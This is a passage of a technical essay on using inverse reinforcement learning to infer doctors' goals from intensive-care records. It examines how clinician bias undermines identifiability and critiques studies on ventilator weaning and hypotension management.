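# Recovering Clinical Objectives from the Decisions of Biased Physicians

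## Inferring goals from treatment records, and how bias distorts the answer

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a decision-maker's goals from a record of decisions. A researcher supplies the situations a person faced and the action they took in each, and an algorithm searches for a reward function. This function assigns numerical scores to situations and actions to represent what the person was trying to achieve. Ng and Russell gave the problem its first formal treatment in machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming the behavior was optimal. Economists had done something similar since the 1940s under the name "revealed preference". Hospitals now hold years of electronic records of vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and procedures, which makes doctors an obvious subject for the same methods.

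Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods rely on the near-optimality assumption, which is that observed decisions are close to the best available for the decision-maker's goals. A doctor who misjudges risk, fears a lawsuit or acts on something a nurse mentioned in the corridor will therefore look, in the data, like a doctor with different goals.

### What the goals are for

The most practical use is in software that recommends treatments. Its builders often use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act in whatever way earns the most reward over time. Someone has to specify that reward, and it is easy to get wrong. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describe a case involving sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A research team penalized high scores on a scale of organ failure, and the resulting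 program recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Critics pointed out that these patients had been treated aggressively in the records and still had high scores, so treatment was associated with the penalty, and the data held no examples of such patients going untreated. Riachi and colleagues also describe how a program that chooses tests as well as treatments might stop ordering blood tests, because bad results can't be penalized if the tests are never done. A reward learned from doctors' own decisions might avoid such mistakes.

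Hospitals could also use recovered goals to audit care. A clinician who treats early may put more weight on prevention, and one who orders many tests may be more averse to risk. Riachi and colleagues suggest that fitted reward functions could reveal such preferences. Doctors also find some of what they value hard to put into words. An experienced emergency physician can routinely decide whom to test for a heart attack without being able to say how many needless tests are worth accepting to avoid one missed case. IRL appears to provide that number.

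How accurate the inferred reward must be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a false reward is good enough if the goal is only to imitate someone, as long as it leads to the right actions. It is not good enough for any of the uses above. A recommender meant to improve on doctors' decisions, for example, has to be based on what the doctors were trying to achieve when they fell short.

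### States, actions and rewards at one bedside

A doctor treating a patient with sepsis in intensive care uses blood pressure, laboratory values and other measurements to adjust intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The doctor adjusts them again as the patient gets better or worse. Riachi and colleagues describe how one group modeled these decisions mathematically. The group sorted patients' measurements into 750 *states* and defined 25 *actions*, each combining one of five dose levels of fluid with one of five dose levels of the drugs. A *policy* is a rule, possibly involving chance, for choosing the doctor's action in each state. The *reward* was +100 if the patient survived 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

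The analyst makes later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a *discount factor* once for each step of delay. The group chose 0.99, so a death twenty steps away counts as −82, and a late death weighs almost as much as an early one. With a factor of 0.9, the same death would count as −12, and a policy that merely postponed deaths would look quite good.

The *long-run value* of an action in a state is the discounted reward that the doctor can expect after taking it and choosing as well as possible from then on. Long-run value matters in medicine because, as Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019) explain in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, treatment is a sequence of decisions, each of which depends on the patient's response to the earlier ones, and the benefit may come late. Ordinary reinforcement learning works out the best policy from the reward, whereas IRL infers the reward from the policy.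 To do this, the analyst also needs a model of how patients respond to each action and a description of the state that leaves out nothing important, both of which are hard to get in a hospital.

### From choices to a reward

Nobody picks the best action every time, so the methods leave room for slips. The usual formula comes from Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007):

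P(a | s) ∝ exp(α · Q(s, a))

P(a | s) is the probability that the doctor takes action a in state s, Q(s, a) is the long-run value of that action, and α represents how confident the analyst is that the doctor chooses well. At α = 0, every action is equally likely. If one treatment is worth one point more than another, α = 1 makes it 2.7 times as likely and α = 3 makes it about 20 times as likely. As α grows, the doctor becomes nearly certain to choose the best action. Researchers call this noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality, the latter because the formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics.

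To fit the model, the analyst assigns a starting probability to each candidate reward function, calculates how likely the recorded decisions would be under each one, and updates by Bayes' theorem. The result is a probability distribution over these functions. Ramachandran and Amir expected this, since a typical data set holds too little information to identify a single answer. They give an example with only four states in which at least three quite different reward functions explain the same behavior. Even in the best case, the formula yields only relative weights, because doubling every reward and halving α leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the expert is trying to maximize total reward and follows a policy that stays the same over time, but a resident's policy changes while they are still learning the job.

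Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, came at the ambiguity from another side. If every situation is worth zero, then any behavior at all is optimal, so it is not enough to ask for a reward under which the observed behavior is optimal. Their method works with features, things one can count over a whole course of events. In a hospital these might be days of stay or blood draws. The model has to reproduce the average counts: if the doctors' patients averaged six blood draws and four days in bed, so must the model's. Many probability distributions over courses of treatment would satisfy this, and Ziebart and colleagues take the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most spread out, because it commits the analyst to nothing beyond the averages. The answer has a familiar shape:

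P(course of treatment) ∝ exp(total reward of that course)

where the total reward is a weighted sum of the features. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the same formula and the same way of fitting it. The algorithm compares the feature counts in the records with those the model currently produces and moves the weights to close the gap. If doctors draw more blood than the model does, the weight on blood draws goes up. It goes up by the same amount whether they drew the blood for the patient's good or because the ward has always done so.

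The two formulas can disagree. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first turn. Noisy choice at each junction gives the lone route 50% and the others 25% each, while the maximum entropy model gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues modeled the routes of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, and their model's predictions matched 78.8% of the distance driven on new trips, compared with 77.3% for the junction-by-junction version. Their practical algorithm assumes that chance events have only a limited effect on behavior, which is easier to accept for roads than for patients. A later variant, which adds a bonus for randomness at each step, avoids this approximation. Skalse and Abate count that variant, noisy choice and plain optimality as the three standard models of behavior in IRL, and each is a form of the near-optimality assumption.

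### One threshold, three explanations

A doctor who orders a test whenever the chance of disease exceeds 2% must be indifferent about testing at exactly 2%. Testing a hundred patients at that risk prevents two missed cases but leads to 98 needless tests, so to this doctor one missed case is as bad as 49 needless tests. (This assumes the test is infallible. A fallible test changes the numbers but not the reasoning.) *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the general rule that the harm of a needless test divided by the harm of a missed case equals the odds of disease at the threshold. A man who would accept a biopsy once his risk of prostate cancer reached 20% therefore treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy.

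The 2% is realistic. Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, calculated a threshold of 2.0% for acute coronary syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes heart attacks. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, a trial protocol, cites 1.8% for blood clots in the lung. Those calculations derive a threshold from the harms. An analyst inferring a doctor's goals works backward from the threshold to the harms, which is reliable only if the doctor's estimate of the chance of disease matches the analyst's.

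Suppose the analyst knows each patient's true chance of disease and finds that the doctor treats everyone above 2% and no one below. The true odds at that threshold are 1 to 49. If the doctor's beliefs are accurate and the doctor considers only the patient's welfare, a missed case counts 49 times as much as an unnecessary treatment. If the doctor instead perceives double the true odds, the perceived odds at the threshold are 2 to 49, and a missed case counts 24.5 times as much. The weight given to the patient's welfare is also 24.5 if the doctor's beliefs are accurate but half of the 49 comes from fear of a lawsuit.

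| Account | Chance the doctor perceives at the cut | Doctor's weight on a missed case | Patient's share | Cut that would suit the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs, no fear of suits | 2% | 49 | 49 | 2% |
| Doctor doubles the odds | 3.9% | 24.5 | 24.5 | 3.9% |
| Half the weight is fear of a suit | 2% | 49 | 24.5 | 3.9% |

All three accounts predict the same choices for every patient, so collecting more records would not help tell them apart. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that no amount of this data could single out one explanation. The difference matters to patients because, for someone with a 3% risk, the test is worth having under the first account but not under the other two.

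More than three accounts are possible. Let k be the factor by which the doctor overstates the odds and s the patient's share of the doctor's concern. Then the patient's weight is 49 × s / k, which is one equation with two unknowns. If the doctor overstates the odds by a factor of two and half of the concern is about lawsuits, the patient's weight is 12.25. If the doctor understates the odds by half and has no concern about lawsuits, it is 98. If the doctor understates the odds by half and half of the concern is about lawsuits, it is 49, the same as for the first doctor in the table, even though this doctor misjudges the risk and worries about lawsuits.

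Both departures from the first account have some support. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* surveyed 553 primary care practitioners and found that they overestimated the probability of disease both before and after a test result. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* found the same among 414 family physicians in Istanbul, in all six clinical scenarios. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* cites medicolegal pressure as the reason that doctors, especially in the United States, investigate patients they are convinced have no clot. This evidence doesn't give a value of k or s for a particular doctor, but it does make k = 1 and s = 1 a poor default.

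### Where the distortions come from

Doctors hold wrong beliefs about how likely a disease is or what a treatment does, and choose sensibly given those beliefs. Their diagnostic skill is limited, and a doctor who cannot tell sick patients from healthy ones may test widely and so appear especially worried about missing cases. They respond to incentives such as liability or pay, which are part of the doctor's goals but not the patient's. They repeat actions out of habit, their own or the hospital's, even when those actions no longer serve any goal they would defend. They also use unrecorded information, such as a patient's gray face or a remark from the family, so a well-judged decision looks arbitrary to anyone who has only the record.

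These problems lead to different errors. In the lawsuit case, IRL infers the doctor's reward correctly, because that doctor does give a missed case a weight of 49, but an analyst would be wrong to read the 49 as a clinical value. When the doctor has wrong beliefs, IRL infers the wrong reward. When the records leave out information, the doctor may have made no error, but an analyst looking for bias will find some anyway. Riachi and colleagues give an example of how a missing variable misleads. Doctors monitor very sick patients more often, and those patients' organ failure scores may stay high. If the data on test orders leave out the treatments, frequent testing appears to lead to bad scores.

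### Random and systematic error

Noisy choice works for random error. If the doctor in the first account loses one point for a needless test and 49 for a missed case, and α = 3, the formula predicts that the doctor will test 18% of patients whose risk is 1%, 50% of those at 2%, and 95% of those at 4%. The doctor makes mistakes both above and below 2%, but the even split still falls there, so an analyst who finds it can infer the 49-point loss. With more records, the analyst can locate it more precisely. The mistakes are also informative, because people make more of them when two options are close in value.

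A doctor who doubles the odds always errs in the same direction, so the whole curve sits where a doctor with different values would have put it and looks just as clean. More records only make the analyst more confident in the wrong number. In principle, noise leaves a faint trace of the doubling, but none of the lawsuit explanation. At a true risk of 4%, the doctor who doubles the odds would test slightly less often than the accurate doctor with different values, but the difference is under a percentage point, and a small change in the assumed shape of the noise would erase it.

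*Human irrationality* (2021) tested this in simulation. In one test, an agent on a grid walks to a nearby reward instead of a distant one because it plans at most four steps ahead. An analyst who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better. Similarly, a doctor who plans only to the end of the shift would seem not to care about the patient's kidneys next month. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. When the algorithm had the correct model of the agent's irrationality, the irrationality sometimes improved the inference.

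Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the model of the doctor can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. In their longer paper, they single out two parameters, the discount factor and the account of how actions change the state. Both are a problem in medicine, because nobody records how far ahead a doctor was looking and doctors are prone to misjudge the effects of treatment. The longer paper also shows that the ordinary ambiguity of rewards does no harm if the reward is used in the setting where it was learned, but that there is no such guarantee in a new setting.

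*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) is more encouraging. It contains a similar worst-case result, that arbitrarily small errors in the human model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. But in its experiments, which covered several biases and environments, the reward error kept shrinking as the human model improved. The paper also proves an upper bound on the error, under a mathematical condition on the human's policy that Skalse and Abate criticize as largely unexamined. The experiments seem the better guide to what usually happens, and they support building more realistic models of doctors. But they cannot rule out a large error at a particular hospital, where the analyst does not know the true reward and so cannot measure the error.

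### Why behavior alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an algorithm cannot work out both the biases and the goals without further assumptions.

They split a person into two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the *planner* p, which includes the person's rationality and biases, turns R into a policy p(R). They assume that the observer sees only the policy but knows it perfectly. Even then, every pair (p, R) that produces the policy fits the evidence equally well. Their first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose the planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward. Behavior by itself therefore rules out no goal. Acting on a guess about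 the reward is also risky, because for any policy someone adopts, there is a possible reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Preferring simple explanations to complicated ones resolves the problem in most results of this kind, but the main part of the paper shows that it does not resolve this one. A pair counts as simpler if a shorter computer program can describe it. Every pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs are hardly any longer, because a few extra instructions turn the policy into any of them. The first describes a doctor who wants nothing and simply carries out the policy. The second describes a doctor who wants, in each situation, to perform exactly the act that he or she does perform. The third describes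 a doctor who wants to avoid exactly those acts and always chooses the worst option by his or her own standards.

The same trick works on a sensible explanation, such as the true planner paired with the true reward. Negating both leaves the behavior unchanged and makes the description barely longer, but under the new explanation the doctor wants patients to die and is systematically bad at bringing it about. We therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations by preferring the simpler one.

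Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, the remaining step, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's biases must include how strong each one is in each situation. For example, they ask why an irrelevant number should affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, both between and within cultures, and even with their own earlier answers. A particular split between goal and bias therefore contains information that is not in the behavior. The argument also requires a reasonable programming language, because the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a contrived one, and "reasonable" has no settled definition.

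Treatment records alone cannot rule out a doctor who is trying to kill patients and failing. People reject that explanation because of beliefs they already hold about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs, which observation alone cannot supply, *normative assumptions*. They also point out that people often agree when judging one another's lapses, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions.

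For medical records the absurd pairs are probably the lesser worry, because an analyst can rule them out by assumption. That assumption doesn't rule out any of the three accounts of the 2% doctor. A preference for simplicity would favor the account in which the doctor has accurate beliefs and no fear of lawsuits, but surveys of doctors' probability estimates give some reason to think that account is wrong. Observing the doctor in more settings can resolve some of the older ambiguities in IRL, where the person observed is optimal, but it may not help here because a bias of unknown form can persist across settings.

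### What can narrow it down

Something outside the treatment records has to determine k and s. The simplest approach is to assume their values. Assuming that the testing doctor is near-optimal amounts to setting k = 1, and reading the result as a clinical value sets s = 1 as well. Some restriction is necessary, but Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) stress in *Inverse Decision Modeling* that it need not go as far as perfect optimality. An analyst can allow a bias of a stated form, such as short-sightedness or a constant exaggeration of risk, and estimate its size together with the goal. This is more realistic, but it relies on the stated form being correct.

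Other kinds of evidence are better where they exist. To learn k, a researcher can ask doctors how likely they think the disease is, or check how many patients at each level of apparent risk turned out to have it. To learn s, the researcher can study a place where liability law changed while the patient population stayed the same. The rival accounts make the same predictions about existing records but different ones about interventions. If all three doctors are shown accurate risk figures, the one who had been doubling the odds should raise the treatment threshold from 2% to 3.9%, while the other two should keep theirs. If the threat of lawsuits is removed, only the third doctor's threshold should change.

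Asking clinicians which past decisions they now regard as mistakes can also help, because their answers provide the normative assumptions that the records lack.

All of this evidence needs interpretation. What a doctor says about a written case may differ from the belief the same doctor acts on during a night shift. If a doctor keeps testing at 2% after the threat of lawsuits has gone, the doctor may have been concerned only with the patient all along, or the testing may have become a habit.

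## Taking patients off ventilators: different goals that predict the same decisions

Intensive care patients who stay on a ventilator too long may develop pneumonia or delirium, and those who come off too early may need the breathing tube back within two or three days. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review, links both errors to higher mortality. Doctors disagree about the best way to take patients off ventilators, so it would be useful to know how they weigh these risks.

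In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) tried to infer doctors' goals from hospital records when hardly anyone had applied IRL to clinical data. Their method is now mainly of historical interest, but their results are still worth studying because they show with real patients how a model can predict doctors' decisions without revealing their goals.

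### Eight actions and seven weights

Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017) wrote the reward by hand in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, drawing on guidelines from the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. They found that their program's behavior depended heavily on the relative weights of the reward's parts, and suggested IRL as a more principled way to design the reward. Yu and colleagues kept the formula and set out to learn the weights.

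In their model, a doctor chooses every ten minutes whether the patient is on or off the ventilator and which of four dose levels of propofol, a sedative, to give. That makes eight actions. The state consists of 13 features, such as age, heart rate, oxygen measurements and whether the patient is currently on the ventilator. The reward has seven weights:

| Weight | What it multiplies | Inferred value |
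|---|---|---|
| C1 | Reward for heart rate, breathing rate and blood acidity within safe ranges | 0.26 |
| C2 | Penalty for a change of more than 20% in these signs between steps | 0.06 |
| C3 | Reward for taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| C4 | Reward for each further step off it | 0.12 |
| C5 | Penalty, while off it, for each of three oxygenation criteria not met | 0.08 |
| C6 | Each further step on the ventilator | 0.28 |
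| C7 | Penalty for putting the patient back on | 0.02 |

The weights each lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they could only show the relative importance of considerations that the analysts had already chosen. They could not show that a doctor removed a tube because the ward needed the bed, since demand for beds was not one of those considerations.

The weights are also hard to compare because they multiply quantities of different sizes. Under the formula, the reward is higher by the full C1 when heart rate is well inside its range than when it is far outside, while a 30% jump in heart rate lowers the reward by only a tenth of C2. Doubling C2 would probably change few decisions, so C2 is hard to infer from them.

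### How the search works

Yu and colleagues first tried apprenticeship learning, a method from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, works out the best policy for them, and calculates how much of each feature that policy accumulates on average. It then compares these totals with the doctors' totals, picks new weights that emphasize the difference, and repeats until the totals nearly match.

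The method never converged on the ventilator records. Yu and colleagues attributed this to features whose totals depend on how long a patient stays and how often the breathing tube is inserted and removed. A patient ventilated for three days accumulates 432 ten-minute steps and one ventilated for two days accumulates 288, even if their doctors have identical goals. Length of stay also depends on the patient's condition, the ward's shortage of beds and the doctor's personal style, so the totals could not separate expert policies from others.

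Yu and colleagues used the Bayesian IRL of Ramachandran and Amir, which applies the noisy-choice formula to score each decision separately, in the state where the doctor made it. They treated all weights as equally plausible at the start and explored them by a random walk on a grid. At each step, the algorithm proposes a neighboring set of weights, estimates the long-run value of every action under that set, and calculates how probable the doctors' recorded actions would be. It moves to the new set if those actions become more probable, and moves half the time if they become half as probable. Over a long walk, it visits each set of weights about in proportion to that set's probability given the recorded actions.

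Each proposed set of weights requires solving the treatment problem again. Yu and colleagues did this with fitted Q-iteration, which starts with the immediate reward of each recorded step and then repeatedly adds the best value available from the next state, using decision trees to smooth the estimates. This avoids building a separate model of how patients respond, but errors in the value estimates affect the inferred weights.

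Switching methods solved the convergence problem but did not remove its cause. If bed shortages influence when doctors remove breathing tubes, that influence is still present in the decisions when an algorithm scores them one at a time, and the algorithm has to attribute it to one of the seven weights.

A random walk of this kind produces many plausible sets of weights. Ramachandran and Amir recommend averaging them, since the distribution often has several peaks. Yu and colleagues report only the set at which their search stabilized. The spread across sets would have shown whether the data were sufficient to distinguish a weight of 0.28 from one of 0.14.

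### A lead of 0.4 percentage points

The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at one Boston hospital. Yu and colleagues used 707 admissions in which patients received propofol, 566 for training and 141 for testing. They compared policies based on the inferred weights, one set of seven equal weights and three sets of random weights. For each policy they measured action match, the share of the doctors' recorded actions that it predicted. The table gives each set's values for C3 to C6, which cover coming off the ventilator, staying off it and staying on it.

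| Weights | C3 | C4 | C5 | C6 | Both actions | Ventilator | Propofol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 53.9% | 99.7% | 54.2% |
| Equal | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 53.5% | 99.6% | 53.9% |
| Random 1 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 23.5% | 45.7% | 51.0% |
| Random 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 14.1% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Random 3 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 17.2% | 34.9% | 54.1% |

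The inferred weights beat the equal ones by 0.4 percentage points, or roughly 600 of the about 150,100 steps in the test set. An average test patient contributed 1,065 steps, so the difference is little more than half of one patient's record.

Yu and colleagues call it surprising that the two sets of weights differ so much when the policies perform alike. They still conclude that doctors give higher priority to stable vital signs and time on the ventilator, and lower priority to the rest. But the test gives almost as much support to the claim that doctors care about all seven things equally. The identifiability problem therefore appears in real records too. Replacing the inferred reward, in which C6 is 14 times C7, with the equal-weight reward barely changes the predictions.

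A larger lead would have been stronger evidence against equal weights, but it still would not have shown that doctors use the inferred weights. Another set of weights might match their decisions just as well, or the doctors might be following a habit that happens to produce the decisions the reward predicts.

The 99.7% match in the ventilator column, for example, does not by itself show insight into when doctors remove the tube. The state includes whether the patient is on the ventilator, and doctors rarely change that in any given ten minutes. If an average record contains two changes, a rule that always leaves the ventilator as it is would match 99.8% of the decisions, even though it has no clinical goal.

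The paper's main finding, that clinicians attend more to heart rate and breathing rate than to oxygenation, is based on which features the learned policy relied on most when choosing actions. But the policy with equal weights had the same top three features (age, heart rate and breathing rate), so learning the weights was not needed to get this result. The ranking is also a poor guide to goals, since age comes first but is not part of the reward.

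### What the random weights add

The random weights were a less demanding comparison than equal weights, but they do show that the choice of weights matters, since some ways of weighting the seven considerations predict the doctors' decisions badly. But three draws are a tiny sample of the possible weights, so beating them is little evidence of how many other sets would predict as well as the inferred one.

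The random sets also failed mostly on ventilator decisions. On propofol, the third random set matched 54.1% of doses, against 54.2% for the inferred weights, although its weight on C6 is 0.04 and the inferred weight is 0.28. Yu and colleagues report that learning was slow and unstable with the random sets, so some of the random sets' poor results may come from policies that were not the best available for those weights.

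### Missing deaths and "expert" cases

Yu and colleagues, like Prasad and colleagues before them, included only admissions that ended in a successful discharge. Prasad and colleagues reasoned that deaths in intensive care mostly have causes beyond the weaning decision. That may be true, but the doctors did not know at the time which patients would survive. The exclusion removes the worst possible consequence of taking a patient off the ventilator too early from the data, and the reward has no term for death either. A doctor who kept a frail patient on the ventilator for fear that they would die will therefore seem cautious for no reason. The algorithm may then account for the caution by assigning value to time on the ventilator itself.

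Yu and colleagues labeled a case "expert" if the patient was intubated only once and passed the breathing trials that test readiness to come off the ventilator, and "non-expert" otherwise. Their method predicted propofol doses least well in the expert cases. It matched 44.5% of doses in those, 48.5% where the patient had one intubation but failed a breathing trial, and 63.4% where the patient had several intubations. If the method had recovered what good doctors aim for, one would expect it to predict the expert cases best.

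Their explanation is that non-experts' decisions deviate further from the true reward, which makes the space of rewards easier to explore. This is hard to accept because the equal weights, which involve no exploration, show the same pattern (44.4%, 48.4% and 62.8%). The pattern also appears in a later program that infers no reward. In *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Ren and Dong (2020) trained a policy partly to copy clinicians, and it matched 37% of doses in expert cases and 47% in cases with multiple intubations. The difference probably comes from the records, perhaps because doctors vary the dose less in patients who go back on the ventilator.

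The labels are also doubtful because they describe how the patient fared, not which doctor was in charge. An excellent doctor with very sick patients will have many cases labeled "non-expert".

### A plus sign where the text describes a cost

The formula printed by Yu and colleagues adds C6 for each further step on the ventilator, although they describe the term as a penalty for each additional hour. They seem to have inherited this discrepancy from Prasad and colleagues, whose 2017 formula has the same plus sign even though they write that the system accumulates negative rewards for time on the ventilator. A negative C6 would resolve the discrepancy in the 2017 version, but not in the later one, because Yu and colleagues restrict every weight to between 0 and 1.

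If their program followed the printed formula, the largest inferred weight rewards keeping patients on the ventilator, which is the opposite of what they conclude.

The match rates suggest that the program did add C6. If it had subtracted C6, the ventilator terms for a single step would favor taking the patient off under both the inferred weights and the first random set, even with all three oxygenation criteria unmet. Yet the inferred weights matched 99.7% of ventilator decisions and the random set matched 45.7%. With the plus sign, the inferred weights favor staying on and the equal weights never favor coming off, whereas all three random sets favor coming off once the criteria are met. That fits the gap in the table much better. This calculation is only a hint, because it ignores vital signs and effects on later steps, and confirming the sign would require checking the program. Measuring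 action match could not have exposed the problem, because a reward with the wrong sign can still predict what doctors do.

### Later attempts

Recent papers still cite the 2019 conclusion. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, cite it as an example of inferring clinicians' implicit tradeoffs, and the review *Beyond Prediction* (2025) reports that IRL applied to propofol records revealed that clinicians prioritize physiological stability. There seem to be few follow-up studies on weaning itself. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) names only the 2017 and 2019 papers on that topic.

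Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *InfCTI-ImpCTI*, tried to infer the goals behind ventilator settings, again with MIMIC-III. They replaced the seven weights with a neural network, then trained a policy on the reward it produced. That policy matched 73% of clinicians' choices of one pressure setting, compared with 65% for a program with a hand-designed reward, and they took the closer match as evidence that the inference had succeeded. But their method trains the reward network alongside another that learns to imitate clinicians, so some resemblance is expected whether or not the reward is right. They also checked that the reward varied with measurements doctors care about, such as blood oxygen, but they used absolute values, so a reward that favored low oxygen would also have passed.

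*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a sampler that handles continuous measurements and scales better than Ramachandran and Amir's. Such a sampler could estimate the spread of plausible weights, which the 2019 paper left out, but it could not narrow that spread where different weights predict the same decisions.

Other researchers have avoided inferring the whole objective from doctors' decisions. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, let experts supply the reward and inferred only the safety limits that clinicians observe. Albers, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Relative Consequences of Mechanical Ventilation from Observational Data Using Game-Based Comparisons*, compared patterns of ventilated breathing by what happened to patients shortly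 afterward, using measures such as airway pressure and oxygenation. Because they did not infer goals from doctors' choices, they did not have to assume that doctors choose well, but their method estimates what harms patients, not what doctors want. The ranking of breathing patterns changed with the patient group, the time and the measure of harm, which is a reason to doubt that one set of weights suits all patients.

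*Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns each clinician's preferences, such as a liking for small adjustments, from the proposals they accept. Adding these preferences let the system predict 74.3% of the variation in recorded settings, up from 70.7%, and raised clinicians' overall rating from 3.89 to 4.11 out of 5. The ratings are evidence that clinicians found the advice more acceptable. As before, better prediction doesn't show what clinicians are aiming for, because a liking for small adjustments could be a considered view about safety or just a habit.

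Some of the newest ventilator projects design the reward by hand instead of inferring it. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings* (Chang and Kuo, 2026) compares five reward designs based on clinical guidance. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed with healthcare professionals, that rewards ventilator-free days and healthy physiological readings.

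## Treating low blood pressure: checking recovered goals with a clinician

A clinician who read the ventilator formula closely might have noticed that it rewards keeping patients on the machine, an error that action match could not expose. In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020) inferred a reward from records of how doctors treated low blood pressure. They designed it for clinicians to read closely, then showed it to a practicing intensive care doctor.

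Low blood pressure, or hypotension, can deprive the organs of blood. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can cut off blood to the gut. Doctors disagree on how to apply the existing treatment guidelines. An intensivist may describe the goal as raising the pressure and forget to add that the dose should stay low. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez hoped that IRL would reveal such unspoken goals.

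### How adversarial IRL works

They adapted a method called adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed on simulated control tasks. It trains two programs against each other. One is a policy that chooses treatments. The other, the *discriminator*, takes a single step of care (the patient's state, the treatment and the state that followed) and estimates the probability that it came from a real doctor. Training repeats four operations:

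1. Run the current policy and collect the steps it produces.
2. Train the discriminator to tell these steps from the doctors' steps.
3. Convert the discriminator's estimates into a reward, which is higher for steps that look more like a doctor's.
4. Retrain the policy to earn more of that reward.

The process ends when the discriminator does no better than a coin toss. Its estimate has a fixed form:

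D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and f is a score the discriminator learns. The reward in the third operation is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s).

Suppose doctors give a vasopressor to 80% of patients in some state and the current policy gives it to 50%. If both encounter that state equally often, the best discriminator estimates a 62% chance that a step with the drug came from the doctors and a 29% chance for a step without it. The rewards are +0.47 and −0.92, so the policy shifts toward the drug. Once the policy also gives the drug to 80% of patients, both estimates are 50% and both rewards are zero, so they no longer shift the policy.

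At that point f is simply the logarithm of how often doctors choose each action. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, points out that an analyst could get the same information from the doctors' choice frequencies. It shows that doctors favor the drug in this state, but not whether they value its immediate effect or what it leads to later. Fu and colleagues therefore split the score:

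f = g(s) + γ · h(s′) − h(s)

The term g is the candidate for the doctor's real reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. The function h accounts for *shaping*, changes to the reward that leave behavior the same. For example, an analyst could add a bonus whenever a patient's pressure recovers and an equal penalty whenever it drops again. With suitable discounting, the bonuses and penalties cancel over the stay and no decision changes.

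Fu and colleagues prove that g matches the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the patient's state, each action's result is certain, and the possible states are sufficiently connected. Kang adds that training must reach its exact endpoint, and shows that the ambiguity can return if any of these conditions fails.

At least two of the method's assumptions are doubtful in intensive care. The same dose can work for one patient and not for another who looks the same in the records. Doctors also care about the dose itself, which a reward based only on the patient's measurements leaves out. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez gave keeping the dose low as their example of an unspoken goal, but their reward could not express it directly.

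### Working without new patients

The current policy is easy to run in a simulator, but running it in a hospital would mean trying half-trained policies on patients. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez had only the records of 16,502 adults in MIMIC-III. They divided each stay into half-hour steps and sorted fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, giving 25 possible actions.

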